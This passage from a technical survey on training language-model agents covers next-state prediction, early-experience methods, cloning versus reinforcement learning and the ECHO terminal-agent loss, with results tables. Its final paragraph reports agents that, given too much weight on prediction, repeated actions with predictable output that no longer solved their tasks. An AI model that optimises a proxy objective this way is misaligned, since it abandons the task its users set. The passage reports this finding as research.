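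This suggests that the expert's actions alone may not be enough, but the model was also much smaller than those in the original study. A proper test would be to train one of the original models with $K=0$ and the same number of prediction examples.

It also isn't clear that the alternative actions have to come from the agent itself. For next-state prediction in ScienceWorld, Zhang and colleagues picked all the alternatives at random from the permitted actions, and in travel planning they tried every available action. On WebShop they mixed the model's suggestions with random choices. Seeing a wide range of consequences may matter more to an agent's training than seeing the consequences of its own likely mistakes.

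### When next-state prediction gets in the way

In their main experiments, Cai and colleagues tried three alternatives at each step. They compared models with and without a next-state prediction stage and averaged the results over three training runs. The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Training after the prediction stage | Model size | ALFWorld, without and with prediction | WebShop, without and with prediction |
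|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning on 32 recordings | 1.5 billion | 12.0, 3.1 | 4.2, 2.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 74.0, 76.8 | 59.4, 67.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 84.6, 86.7 | 70.6, 73.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.5 billion | 71.6, 13.2 | 58.6, 54.2 |

With so little cloning, prediction made the small model worse, but it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld success rate from 28.4% to 49.6% before any reinforcement learning. The larger model may have had enough capacity to learn both to predict outcomes and to choose actions, or it may have needed fewer demonstrations to switch from one to the other.

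The last row supports the second idea. The small model did very badly on ALFWorld when it went straight from learning to predict observations to reinforcement learning, but cloning just 32 recordings in between was enough to prevent this. The original study always followed prediction with cloning on far more data, which may be why its results were consistently positive.

Another possible problem is that the next observation often leaves out what the agent needs to know. Suppose the agent has to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet. After it heats the cup, the next observation only confirms that the cup was heated. It omits that the microwave can stay closed and that the agent, still holding the cup, can go straight to the cabinet.

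To supply such facts, Cai and colleagues have the model write down three beliefs and three questions about the environment before it acts. A search finds relevant examples among the recorded transitions, and a larger model uses them to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The agent learns to write the resulting paragraph. This raised success to 69.3% in the four-environment test, and to 83.1% on ALFWorld after reinforcement learning with the small model. Some of the paragraphs are wrong, and people who checked a small sample judged that the evidence supported the claims in 70% of cases.

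*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) changes how training scores the prediction. The usual loss penalises a correct prediction if its wording differs from the actual text. This method uses a separate network to compare the two texts and rewards the model when their meanings are close. Adding it to reinforcement learning on task success improved results by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ² Bench, a customer-service test. Without using expert data, it did better than training on expert data on ALFWorld and about as well on τ² Bench.

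### One step from the expert's path

Every alternative action in the early-experience study starts from a situation the expert reached, and exploration stops after that one action. In the headphones example, the model learns what happens if it clicks "Prev", but not what happens if it then opens an unsuitable product, picks a size and adds the wrong colour. After three mistakes in a row, an agent is in a situation that these data cover no better than the original recordings do.

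Both methods take all their target actions from the expert's own situations, so the model never learns which action to take on the page that follows a wrong click. That page appears in training only as something to predict, whereas DAgger would ask the expert what to do there. Next-state prediction therefore belongs to kind (c) in the earlier table, the observed consequences of the agent's actions, and adds no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

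Training on the consequences of its own actions could help an agent avoid mistakes or recognise the page that follows one. The large gains on WebShop are consistent with this, since a short shopping task gives an agent little time to drift. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cover only short stretches of behaviour. They didn't measure recovery after several wrong actions, so the study can't show whether the benefit lasts once an agent has strayed far from the expert's path.

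Exploration can start from the model's own attempts instead of an expert's path. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which uses next-state prediction as a baseline, has the original model attempt each task four times and trains on three steps from the highest-scoring attempt. These data include situations the agent reached by itself, but they leave out the lower-scoring attempts, which probably contain the most informative mistakes.

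### Practice on complete attempts

Reinforcement learning removes the one-step limit, because the agent acts from the start of a task to the end and trains on the situations it reaches. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their trained models in three environments where a program can check success. They used GRPO, a method in which the model attempts each task several times and is trained to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. The table gives WebShop success rates (%) after this training.

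| Training before reinforcement learning | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 64.8 | 0.8 |
| Cloning | 82.0 | 84.4 | 80.5 |
| Next-state prediction, then cloning | 92.2 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Self-reflection | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

Practice helped far more than either early-experience method alone. It raised the cloned 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 47.3% to 80.5%, while next-state prediction had raised it only to 58.6%. Even after practice, the model that had started with next-state prediction failed less than half as often as the one that had started with cloning. Without any demonstrations, the Llama models almost never succeeded, so they had little reward to learn from, like the *Minecraft* agent that never collected logs.

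The advantage was smaller on ALFWorld, where the 8-billion-parameter model reached 93.8% after cloning and 97.7% after next-state prediction. The average over SearchQA's four question sets is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' report that the gap never reversed. But on MuSiQue, the set that supplied the training questions, the cloned Qwen model scored 47.7, slightly ahead of self-reflection at 46.5 and next-state prediction at 45.9.

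### Does fine-tuning memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more generally. The researchers took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some fine-tuning, then trained one copy further on correct answers and another with reinforcement learning. They trained both copies under one set of rules and tested them under another.

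In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to answer with relative ones such as "slightly left". In a card game, it had to combine four numbers to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The table gives the percentage of correct steps in navigation and of successful card games under the new rules.

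| Task | Before further training | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be a failure of spatial reasoning. The model had probably learned to answer with compass directions whatever the instructions said. The prompt stated the new rule, but the rule had never changed during training, so the model could ignore that part of the prompt without increasing its loss. This resembles the driving networks that ignored traffic lights because the car's speed usually predicted the right action.

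In Chu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning still needed demonstrations, because it worked only after fine-tuning had taught the model to produce answers in a stable format. Their setup also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program, and allowing more revisions improved performance under new rules, so the advantage may come partly from practice with feedback and not only from the reward. The tests changed the rules but didn't put the agent in situations caused by its own mistakes, so they provide little evidence about drift.

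Later work suggests that the choice of data explains part of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies vision-language models and proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to narrow it. In the early-experience results, self-reflection and next-state prediction improved success on unfamiliar tasks, even though both use ordinary supervised losses. Poor generalisation from fine-tuning therefore seems to result from narrow examples rather than from the loss itself.

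### Predicting consequences during practice

Reinforcement learning normally makes little use of failed attempts. If every attempt at a task fails, all the scores equal the group's average, so GRPO has no signal for favoring one attempt over another. If each of 16 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, all 16 fail 44% of the time. But failed attempts still contain error messages, file listings and other results of the agent's actions.

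Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, train on these results too. Their agents type commands into a computer terminal to complete tasks such as processing data or fixing software. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda L_{\text{env}},\qquad L_{\text{env}}=-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O'}\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the attempt, $O$ contains the positions of all text returned by the environment, and $O'$ contains those of the actual terminal output, without standard warnings about badly formatted commands. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.05. The network already computes these probabilities during reinforcement learning, so the extra loss needs no additional attempts and almost no additional computation.

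Unlike the early-experience methods, this one trains on whole attempts. If the agent deletes the wrong file and then runs ten commands to try to repair the damage, it learns to predict the output of all ten. The training data also change as the agent improves and reaches new situations.

Shrivastava and colleagues compared models trained with and without the extra loss on 100 new tasks similar to the training tasks, and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

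| Starting model | New tasks, reward only | New tasks, with prediction | TerminalBench-2.0, reward only | TerminalBench-2.0, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8 billion | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| The same, after cloning 15,000 expert runs | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

The gains are most consistent on similar tasks. Scores on TerminalBench-2.0 roughly doubled for two models, but they come from only 445 attempts, of which the smaller model succeeded in 23 instead of 12. The model that had cloned expert runs gained one success there.

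On the new tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the prediction loss and no expert runs did as well as the cloned model trained without that loss. On TerminalBench-2.0, it closed half of the gap to the cloned model. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that prediction teaches the agent how a terminal responds, while demonstrations also teach it how to plan a harder task.

They also tested whether prediction could work without reward. Starting from the trained 8-billion-parameter model, they let it keep acting but trained it only to predict the terminal's output. Success rose by 3.8 points on the 100 familiar tasks. On two harder sets, it rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points after they discarded attempts with invalid commands. On a third, it fell by 3.9 points. These are the best results from each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

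The drop may have occurred because the output in that third set contained less information about what to do next. A program that crashes usually prints the line with the error, whereas a wrong setting elsewhere in the system may produce no visible output. Too much weight on prediction is also harmful. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, some agents began repeating actions that had easily predictable output but no longer solved the tasks.
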